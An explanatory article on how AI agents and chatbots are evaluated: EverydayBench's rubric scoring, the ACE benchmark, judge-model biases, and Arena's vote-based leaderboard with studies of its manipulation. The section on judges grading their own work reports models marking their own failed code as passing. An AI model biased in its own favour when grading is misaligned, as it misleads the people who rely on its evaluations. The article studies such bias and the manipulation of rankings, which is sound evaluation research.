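At least three people prepare each task and must agree at every step. They first break the request into success criteria, 7.6 per task on average. Some criteria follow from the wording of the request, and others cover implicit needs, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. In a task about renting a studio, one criterion requires the monthly cost of every recommended property to be correct and within the limit. Another requires the property's own listing page to support the rent and availability date. Neither criterion names a property,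 so very different recommendations can pass.

The curators then choose one of three ways to check each criterion. For the Lisbon family, the three might look like this:

| Criterion | Check |
|---|---|
| The listed costs add up to no more than 3,000 euros | A program does the sum |
| The hotel has a family room at the stated price | A model compares the claim with the live page that the agent cites |
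| The pace suits children aged 4 and 9 | A model judge gives a score from 1 to 5 |

The third kind takes the most writing. The curators group the criteria into components, 4.3 per task on average, and write descriptions, called anchors, of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5 on each. Scores of 2 and 4 fall between the anchors. For the pace of the Lisbon trip, the anchor for a 5 might require a rest after lunch and no more than two fixed visits a day. The anchor for a 3 might allow one exhausting day, and a 1 might describe a plan that ignores the children's ages. The curators test the rubric on good and bad outputs and revise it until valid alternatives pass and known failures lose marks.

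### How a plan can score 90% and fail

GPT-5.4 compares claims with web pages and also acts as the judge. To score the components, it receives the agent's output, the rubric and the findings from the other two kinds of check. Those findings inform the score but cannot cause a task to fail on their own. For example, if a cited page will not load, the claim counts as unverified rather than false, and the judge decides how much that affects the score. An output in the wrong format scores 0 on every component.

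The overall score is the weighted average of the component scores divided by 5. A task passes if the overall score is at least 85%, which means a weighted average of at least 4.25, and no component scores below 3. Suppose the Lisbon plan received these scores:

| Component | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-by-day itinerary | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| Costs | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Sources for prices and opening hours | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
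| Suitability for the children | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.5 |

The overall score is 4.5 ÷ 5 = 90%, but the plan fails because it scored 2 for suitability, below the minimum of 3. Without that minimum, a plan with correct sums could pass even if it had days that the children could not manage.

This minimum rarely decides the result. With four equally weighted components, a plan that scores 2 on one component can reach 85% only if it scores 5 on the other three. Across the 1,463 runs in the main ranking, dropping the minimum would let five more runs pass. The 85% cut-off matters far more, since 53.86% of those runs would pass at 75% and only 7.38% at 95%. The ranking of the agents hardly changes for cut-offs between 75% and 90%. EverydayBench therefore shows which agents are stronger more reliably than it shows how often an agent satisfies its user.

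### Pass rates and lost points

The team tested 23 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Of the 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed. Some of the results were:

| Harness and model | All 77 tasks | 12 planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.55% | 58.33% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.55% | 66.67% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.35% | 58.33% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 49.35% | 58.33% |
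| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.05% | 50.00% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.47% | 50.00% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.09% | 25.00% |

Fable leads in planning by only one task, 8 out of 12 against 7, so the planning scores are not enough to rank the best agents.

The harness also affects the pass rate. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 22.08% of tasks in the Goose harness and 12.99% in Qwen Code. Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% in Codex and 32.47% in Qwen Code, but the Codex run used high effort and the Qwen Code run used medium. At medium effort, GPT-6 Sol passed only 28.57% in Codex, so the first two runs do not show that Codex is the better harness.

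To find out why agents lost points, the team counted every component that scored below 5 as a deduction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the deductions by cause, matching human labels in 92 of 100 cases. The table gives deductions per 100 components for four high-scoring configurations and six cheap ones.

| Cause | High-scoring | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research: missing, unsupported or unsuitable information | 29.5 | 32.5 |
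| Implicit needs: overlooked, or noticed but not properly reported | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Delivery: wrong format, contradictions or generic advice | 11.3 | 21.4 |

The most common research fault in the high-scoring group was claiming more than the cited page supported. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested that a bookstore reward customers for referrals with anything from a shoutout to store credit, but its source supported only the shoutout. Such faults usually lowered the score by one point.

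A missed implicit need can ruin the user's plan. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, as a short-term rental and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but did not check the local rules, which can forbid such rentals. In more than half of the high-scoring group's deductions for implicit needs, the missed point did appear in the model's messages or searches, or somewhere in the output where the user was unlikely to notice it. In those cases, a better final draft would help more than further research.

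### Agreement with people, measured by kappa

A judge's scores are useful only if people who apply the same rubric would give similar ones. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which judge and person agree, but two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that a judge and a person each grade two sets of 100 plans:

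| | Mixed set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the plan | 40 | 75 |
| Only the judge passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the person passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the easy set, each grader passes 85 plans, so they would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of plans. The graders agree on 80 plans in each set, but in the easy set this is weak evidence that they respond to the same faults.

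EverydayBench uses a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 4 and 5 count as three quarters of an agreement, and scores of 1 and 5 count as none. Two people scored 72 components from 16 tasks using the same rubric and findings as the judge. The average kappa between judge and person was 0.628, and the kappa between the two people was 0.642. When the team repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the kappa between the people was 0.570. Human agreement therefore varied between exercises by much more than the 0.014 gap between the first two kappas, and on this small sample the judge graded about as well as a second person.

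It did somewhat worse at comparing claims with web pages, where its kappa was 0.709, compared with 0.810 between people. The people in both exercises took the team's criteria as given, so their agreement does not show that the criteria were the right ones.

Judges have improved quickly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of judge models, reports a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o and 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

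### Planted faults and ageing web pages

Huang and colleagues also planted 472 faults in agents' work and counted how many the judge caught. They compared the full method with a judge that had only the rubric and with one that gave a single overall score.

| Planted fault | Overall score only | Rubric only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation replaced by one from another website | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
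| Citation replaced by one from the same website | 77.8% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Value changed, such as a price | 74.2% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| Name changed | 73.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| All faults | 80.7% | 83.1% | 90.7% |

Every judge could spot a citation from an unrelated website. The full method helped most with changed values, the hardest faults for a traveller to notice, but it still missed about one in seven of them. It also flagged 14 of 120 claims that the team had left unchanged. At that rate, a plan with 30 well-supported claims would get three or four false alarms, which is a good reason not to fail a task over a single finding.

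The judge reads live pages, so scores can change with the date of grading. The mean score for one fixed set fell from 68.98% to 63.01% in 20 days and to 61.42% by day 30. Judge noise is an unlikely cause, since five gradings of another fixed set all gave scores between 85.52% and 86.26%, but part of the fall may come from pages that no longer load.

The remedy is to grade each output soon after the agent produces it. When the team ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the agents' overall ranking did not change. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the pairwise rankings stayed the same.

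### ACE and the price of invented facts

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), from the company Mercor, has 400 hidden tasks in shopping, food, gaming and home repairs. Experts such as personal shoppers, chefs and tradespeople wrote the rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each criterion as met or not met.

In one published example, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, wants two cheap laptop models that can run a certain video game "without any lag". The expert turned "without any lag" into minimum benchmark scores for the graphics card and the processor. Another of the nine criteria, a price of no more than 800 Canadian dollars, is a hurdle, which means that a response that fails it scores 0 for the whole task, even if the laptops it lists are fast enough.

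In shopping and gaming, ACE also checks certain claims against the web pages the model retrieved. For each criterion, a response earns 1 point if it meets the criterion with a supported claim, 0 if it does not meet the criterion, and −1 if it appears to meet the criterion but the claim is unsupported. The score is the sum of the points divided by the number of criteria. Suppose a response clears the price hurdle and appears to meet all nine laptop criteria, but two of its claims are unsupported. It scores (7 − 2) ÷ 9 = 56%. Without those two claims, it would have scored 7 ÷ 9 = 78%.

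That penalty suits purchases and bookings, where an invented price can do more harm than a missing one. In the November 2025 results, it brought Gemini 3 Pro's score for providing links in shopping tasks down to −54%, because so many of its links were unsupported. GPT-5 led overall with 56.1%, and o3 Pro led in shopping with 45.4%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are poor evidence about current assistants.

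ACE and EverydayBench treat unstated wishes differently. ACE's first prompts did not ask for prices or links, and the models often left them out. The team considered it unfair to penalise this, so they added a short text to each prompt stating what the user expected. EverydayBench deducts marks for failing to meet some needs that the user never mentions. ACE's choice makes low scores easier to interpret, but the benchmark cannot show whether an assistant would have met those expectations without the added text.

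### The order of answers and criteria

Critics of model judges often cite position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested for it in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, using judges that choose the better of two answers. They swapped the answers, counted the verdicts that changed, and subtracted the number that changed when the judge saw the same prompt twice. Order alone changed 21% of verdicts for one judge from 2024 and 37% for another, but at most 6% for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

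The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge to compare the answers in both orders and combine the verdicts. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points in tests on adversarial data. For a judge with little position bias, the second request may not be worth its cost.

A judge that grades one plan at a time against a rubric may still be influenced by the order in which it reads the possible scores and the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) varied both orders for six models with downloadable weights. Each of five scores appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position about 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured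 the first.

The order of the criteria also affected scores, shifting the average on one criterion by 0.80 points out of 5 in the most extreme case. A shift that large in one of four equally weighted components in EverydayBench would change the overall score by 4 percentage points (0.80 ÷ 5 ÷ 4), enough for a plan at 81% to pass.

Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its preference for certain positions. Giving it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced that preference by about a third. Averaging over several random orders helped more reliably. Three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as ten did, but only strongly biased judges improved much. Xu and colleagues did not test the latest commercial models, so the size of this bias in a judge like GPT-5.4 is unknown.

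### Long answers and emotional ones

Early judges also tended to prefer long answers, which would favour an itinerary padded with unnecessary detail. Results from 2026 differ on how much of this bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on a standard set of conversations. *Judging the Judges* found a clear preference for expanded answers in Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama, a preference for shorter ones in Claude, and almost none in GPT-4o. The two studies measured length bias in different ways, and the first warns against applying its result to other tasks or rubrics.

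All five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment too often chose the worse answer when the better one was padded, even though they were instructed to ignore length. Rewriting answers in an emotional tone also changed many verdicts. Across the tests of padding and tone, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%. Some of these verdicts may be sensible, because padding or an angry tone can make an answer less clear. The experiment did not include human judgments of the rewritten answers.

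Some judges score longer answers higher and others score them lower, so the practical remedy is to test the judge on the benchmark's own task. Developers of a travel benchmark could pad some good plans and some bad ones and see whether the scores change. Padding only the bad plans, as an earlier set of bias tests did, would make a judge that marks down long answers look more accurate than it is.

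### Judges that grade their own work

A model that grades its own output may be too generous. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this happens even with clear yes-or-no criteria. They turned the tests that a piece of code must pass into rubric criteria and had 12 models judge one another's code. A program had already established which tests each piece of code failed, so the correct verdicts were not in dispute.

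Their measure is a ratio:

self-preference = share of the judge's own failures that it marks as passes ÷ the same share for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, so an accurate judge's mistakes can still be heavily in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, and several other judges were close to 1.

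Some of the effect could arise because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. When the team compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The bias was much weaker on a second set of objective criteria, which covered instructions such as "no commas", with most ratios only slightly above 1.

The ratio was smaller with subjective criteria, but the judge's bias toward itself still affected scores. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain. A bonus that large could decide a close ranking such as ACE's, where one point separates first from third.

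Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. A vote cannot eliminate the bias, because the judges share some mistakes. More reasoning did not help, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on the instruction test was 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high effort.

Pombal and colleagues found that many judges also favour models from their own family. This bias could affect EverydayBench, where an OpenAI model grades several other OpenAI models. It would have worked against the two Claude models that came first, so it could have narrowed their lead but cannot explain it. In ACE, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked last among the ten models it graded, so self-preference did not decide that ranking either.

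### Scores that change on a second reading

A judge may give different verdicts when given the same prompt twice. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests on open-ended questions, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7%.

Small changes in score matter most near a pass mark. Huang and colleagues graded 50 fixed outputs five times with each of their three methods. The last column below shows how often a plan with a true score of 86% would fall below the 85% cut-off, assuming its scores follow a bell curve centred on 86%.

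| Method | Mean score | Typical spread (standard deviation) | 86% plan falls below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 61.0% | 4.5 points | 41% |
| Rubric only | 66.7% | 2.6 points | 35% |
| Rubric with evidence from the other checks | 50.1% | 1.4 points | 24% |

The rubric and the evidence each made the scores more consistent. The evidence also lowered the mean score by almost 17 points, which suggests that a judge without it gives credit for claims it can't check. Averaging several gradings would reduce the spread further but cost more.

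A model judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and they cost about 1/37 as much as ordinary model judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, and six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. But all eight had a position bias, and a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was given an emotional tone.

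### Who writes the rubric

Hiring people to write rubrics is expensive, and EverydayBench needed at least three of them for each of its 77 tasks. A language model can write a rubric for any request in seconds. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse grading gets with model-written rubrics, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences.

Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to a favourite. For a walking tour for elderly people, they would include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request did not mention them. Each model judge then chose the better answer without criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with the experts' criteria.

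| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. Scores without a rubric are low partly because the team favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That selection does not explain the difference between the last two columns, because both use the same judges and pairs. Across seven judges, scores were 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the judges' own.

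Generating more rubrics did not close the gap between model-written rubrics and human-written criteria. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it generated 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human-written criteria per request, compared with about 57% with the largest number of its own rubrics tested.

The model-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. The method with the best coverage starts with general criteria chosen by people, so a little human guidance may help a lot. More than half of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of those may have been reasonable additions, but others led the judge to prefer the wrong answer. For example, one user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an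 answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and calculated the result. In travel planning, a rubric like the model's would favour a planner that guesses whether the Lisbon budget includes flights over one that asks.

Even with human rubrics, the best judge was wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge recorded that one answer lacked it but still chose that answer for its better explanation. A judge could also record that a hotel has no lift and still choose the plan for its charming restaurants. ACE's hurdles and EverydayBench's minimum score limit such trade-offs because a good explanation elsewhere in the answer cannot cancel a failure the judge has recorded.

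## Having people compare and grade answers

A benchmark can also ask people which of two outputs they prefer, without having them score either one. Researchers call this a pairwise comparison. Few travellers could say whether a holiday plan deserves 74 or 78 out of 100, but most could say which of two plans they would rather have.

The best-known collection of these judgments belongs to Arena, a website and company formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. It earns money by selling evaluations, including to the labs whose models it ranks.

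### From a vote to a score

On Arena, a user types a request, such as the Lisbon family's, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*). Because the voter wrote the request, a parent who forgot to mention a wheelchair can still vote against a plan full of stairs, whereas the author of a rubric would have to guess that need.

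A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that had mostly met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model one score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where gap = A's score − B's score

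A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To turn a win rate *p* into a gap, the formula runs in reverse:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

If A wins 70% of the time, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 147 points. Gaps near the top of a leaderboard are often much smaller.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 147 | 70.0% |
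| 400 | 90.9% |

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their meetings and B beats C in 60%. The gaps are 147 and 70 points, so A is about 217 points ahead of C and should beat it 78% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. If users do compare A and C and the result is different, the scores are a compromise among all three results.

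Small gaps take a lot of votes to establish. After 3,000 votes between two closely matched models, the 95% margin of error on their gap is about plus or minus 12 points. It would take about 18,500 votes to show that a 5-point lead was more than luck. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. For example, if only one rival is clearly ahead of a model after accounting for the margins of error, the model's best possible rank is second.

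People have some of the same biases as model judges. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula so that neither would affect the scores.

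### Adjusting for style and false claims

Arena corrects for style in the same way. Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points, so the formula includes the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The program fits the scores and estimates how much these features help an answer win at the same time.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of 70 points, and the program attributes 40 of those points to A's longer answers. The adjusted gap is 30 points, so A would win about 54% of the time if the two wrote in the same style. Whether the adjusted gap is fairer depends on the task. A family might reasonably vote for an itinerary with a clear table for each day because it is easier to use. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to unadjusted scores by default because style affected votes differently there than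 in ordinary chat.

A well-presented plan can also contain false information that the voter never checks. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that also considers factual accuracy. For a random sample of comparisons, a system extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins a "factuality" vote, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits scores to both kinds of vote, giving factuality a weight of 25% and human preference 75%.

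Arena checked more than two million claims this way. Answers on the search leaderboard contained nearly ten claims on average, and 89% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, only about 31% of answers with ten claims would be entirely correct (0.89¹⁰). Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as "very pedantic", though, so some of those errors would not matter to a traveller.

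As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between vote-based scores and factuality scores, which is good evidence that votes alone are a weak indicator of whether an answer is accurate.

The adjustment doesn't penalize vague plans, so Arena relies on human votes to do that. A plan containing only "visit a museum in the morning" has no claims to check, so it ties on factuality with a detailed plan whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. The system also checks claims one at a time, so it could miss a problem in a plan that gives the correct opening hours for a castle and a museum but leaves the family ten minutes to travel between them.

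### Scores before anyone has voted

Collecting votes on a new model takes time. On 30 July 2026, Arena added automatic scores, called AutoEval, which can rank a model in under an hour. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. The new model answers requests that users have already sent to other models. The reward model scores the new answer and the earlier one, then converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new answer. Arena treats these probabilities as votes and combines them with human votes on other models to calculate the ranking.

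To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart and in every pair more than 15 points apart, even though a 10-point gap means a win rate of only 51.4%.

The test shows that AutoEval can predict votes, but it also learns voters' mistakes. If voters tend to choose confident plans with wrong prices, the reward model will too. Arena labels the scores as automatic and updates them once enough people have voted.

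### Private testing and uneven sampling

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns who gets to test models there and how often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions privately could publish the best score and withhold the rest.

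Publishing only the best of several noisy scores exaggerates quality, even if all the versions tested are identical. If each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest score among 10 identical versions will be too high by about 15 points on average, and the highest among 27 by about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted one model to the live site twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

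Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. Arena argues more convincingly that new votes after a model's release shrink the advantage. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls towards zero as votes accumulate.

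The paper also estimates a much larger gain, about 100 points from testing 10 versions. Arena pointed out that this figure comes from a simulation and depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. A gain from luck of 10 to 20 points is easier to defend and is enough to reorder closely ranked models.

Private testing can also help a company find a version that Arena's voters particularly like. Meta entered a different Llama 4 model from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then changed its rules and added the public version.

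Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while those from the start-up Reka took part in at most 3.3%. More appearances give a company more user requests to learn from. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

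Arena objected that the result does not show that the same training would raise a score based on human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena depends on the trust of the companies that buy its evaluations.

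In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the public release. The new votes help correct for luck in the first score, but a company can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best.

### Two votes out of 57,477

When the leading models have close scores, very few votes can decide which comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

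In both votes, the second-placed version unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, the effect of a single vote on a score depends on the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. That difference is 0.9 for losing a match with a predicted 90% chance of winning, and 0.5 for losing an even match. A careless vote in a lopsided match can therefore count for almost twice as much as one in an even match.

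A deliberate search found these two votes, and losing two at random would be very unlikely to have the same effect. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that random changes barely affected the overall order. In their own search of the same votes, removing five or reversing three changed the leader. Across several datasets, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average to put one model above another by more than the margins of error.

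The leading versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive to small changes. Huang and colleagues changed which team ranked first in a set of 109,892 basketball games by removing 17 of them. For a user choosing between two models at the top of a leaderboard, the range of possible ranks is more useful than which model is listed first.

Rankings were much more stable on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert graders. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert graders and better questions explain this. However, MT-bench compared only six models, and the top two may have been further apart in score.

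### Votes meant to change the ranking

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) examined how far someone could deliberately move a model in the rankings. It simulated three kinds of manipulation on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes: dishonest votes, requests chosen to suit one model, and extra models entered to affect the scores of others. Each could raise some of the 55 models by 15 to 20 places. Combining chosen requests with extra models raised one model by 45 places.

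The largest changes needed up to 10,000 extra votes, about 10% of the data, but a rise of two or three places often took less than 2%. The number of extra votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. The search leaderboard is closer in size to the test data, which makes it one of the easier ones to manipulate. Arena automatically sends requests that probably need the web to the search leaderboard, so votes on a question about hotels in Lisbon would tend to count there.

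Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site, and their results for dishonest voting assume that the manipulator can tell which models wrote the answers. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, which should stop some attempts. This filtering would be less useful against people who vote honestly but choose their requests to favour one model. To counter them, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by weak models. It reduced the largest gain from adding models to 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

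### Near-copies and the single score

A single score per model can also give the wrong odds even when every vote is honest. If two Lisbon plans are identical except that one has a cheaper lunch on Tuesday, almost everyone will choose the cheaper one. But if a family compares either plan with a week at the beach, the choice depends on whether they like beaches, and the price of one lunch hardly matters. With only one score per plan, the gap between the two Lisbon plans has to be large to explain the first result and small to explain the second.

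Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them. The two models' results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

The team measured the effect with a multiplier on the score gap:

effective gap = *k* × (A's score − B's score)

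The multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. If the predicted win rate between two versions is 70%, the corrected rate should therefore be about 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are also above 1 but less certain.

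Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version is better than the last, because the published scores make the two look closer than direct votes between them do. The simplest remedy is to have people compare the two versions directly.

### When travellers want different things

The Bradley-Terry model also combines everyone's votes into one ranking, whatever their tastes. Suppose 100 people compare two plans for Lisbon, one packed with sights and one with free afternoons:

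| Voters | Prefer the packed plan | Prefer the relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 couples | 54 | 6 |
| 40 families with young children | 6 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The packed plan wins 60% of the votes, which puts it 70 points ahead. A ranking based only on the families' votes would put it about 300 points behind, so the overall winner would be a poor choice for the Lisbon family. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only make the 70-point lead look more certain.

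*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models for differences like this. It calculates that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because each is matched by another user's opposite vote on the same two models (the paper's summary puts the share at nearly two thirds). This is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it sounds, because in any 60–40 split, 40 votes on each side cancel, or 80% of the total, and careless voting could produce the same split.

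Their comparison of languages is more persuasive. Votes agreed much more within a language or language family than across the whole set. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The team then counted the votes that a ranking "covers", meaning those where it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. One overall ranking covered 21% of the votes, while a set of five rankings covered more than 96%.

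Part of that improvement comes from the method, since a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Small language groups can also produce extreme scores by chance. Moondra and colleagues go too far when they call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. They cite a 50-point gap between first and 50th place on Arena's site in May and convert it to a 53% chance that the first-place model beats the 50th. On Arena's scale, the chance is 57%, and enough votes can distinguish a lead of that size from chance.

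Separate rankings by language would help some users, but two Portuguese-speaking families can still want very different holidays. Even if Arena published a ranking for family travel, it would have to average over the different needs of families with toddlers, teenagers or wheelchair users.

### Voting before the trip

People who vote on a travel plan have usually only read it, so their votes measure how good it looks at that point. The Lisbon parents can see that a plan includes a rest after lunch, but they won't know that the hotel is noisy or that the walk to the castle is too steep for a 4-year-old. They may also vote within a minute or two, before checking any prices.

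This is a smaller problem for tasks whose result the user can judge immediately. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can read both poems and know which one they like. For a holiday, the best evidence arrives weeks later, when the voter has no reason to return to the site. Neither Arena's factuality ranking nor its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, measures how the holiday went. The factuality ranking can still catch some wrong prices and opening hours, and Agent Arena uses signals from what people do during a session as well as votes.

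### Professionals as graders

An experienced travel agent would notice some of these faults just by reading the plan. The agent might know that a certain tram is always full in August, or that no family could clear the airport and reach a museum in 40 minutes. Arena has a separate ranking for expert-level requests, which make up 5.5% of the total, but "expert" describes the difficulty of the request, and voters don't have to be specialists.

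Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GDPval in 2025. For the benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations, including concierges, supplied tasks based on their own work, along with the documents or other files they had produced. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's output with the human version, without knowing which was which, and judged the model's work to be better, as good or worse.

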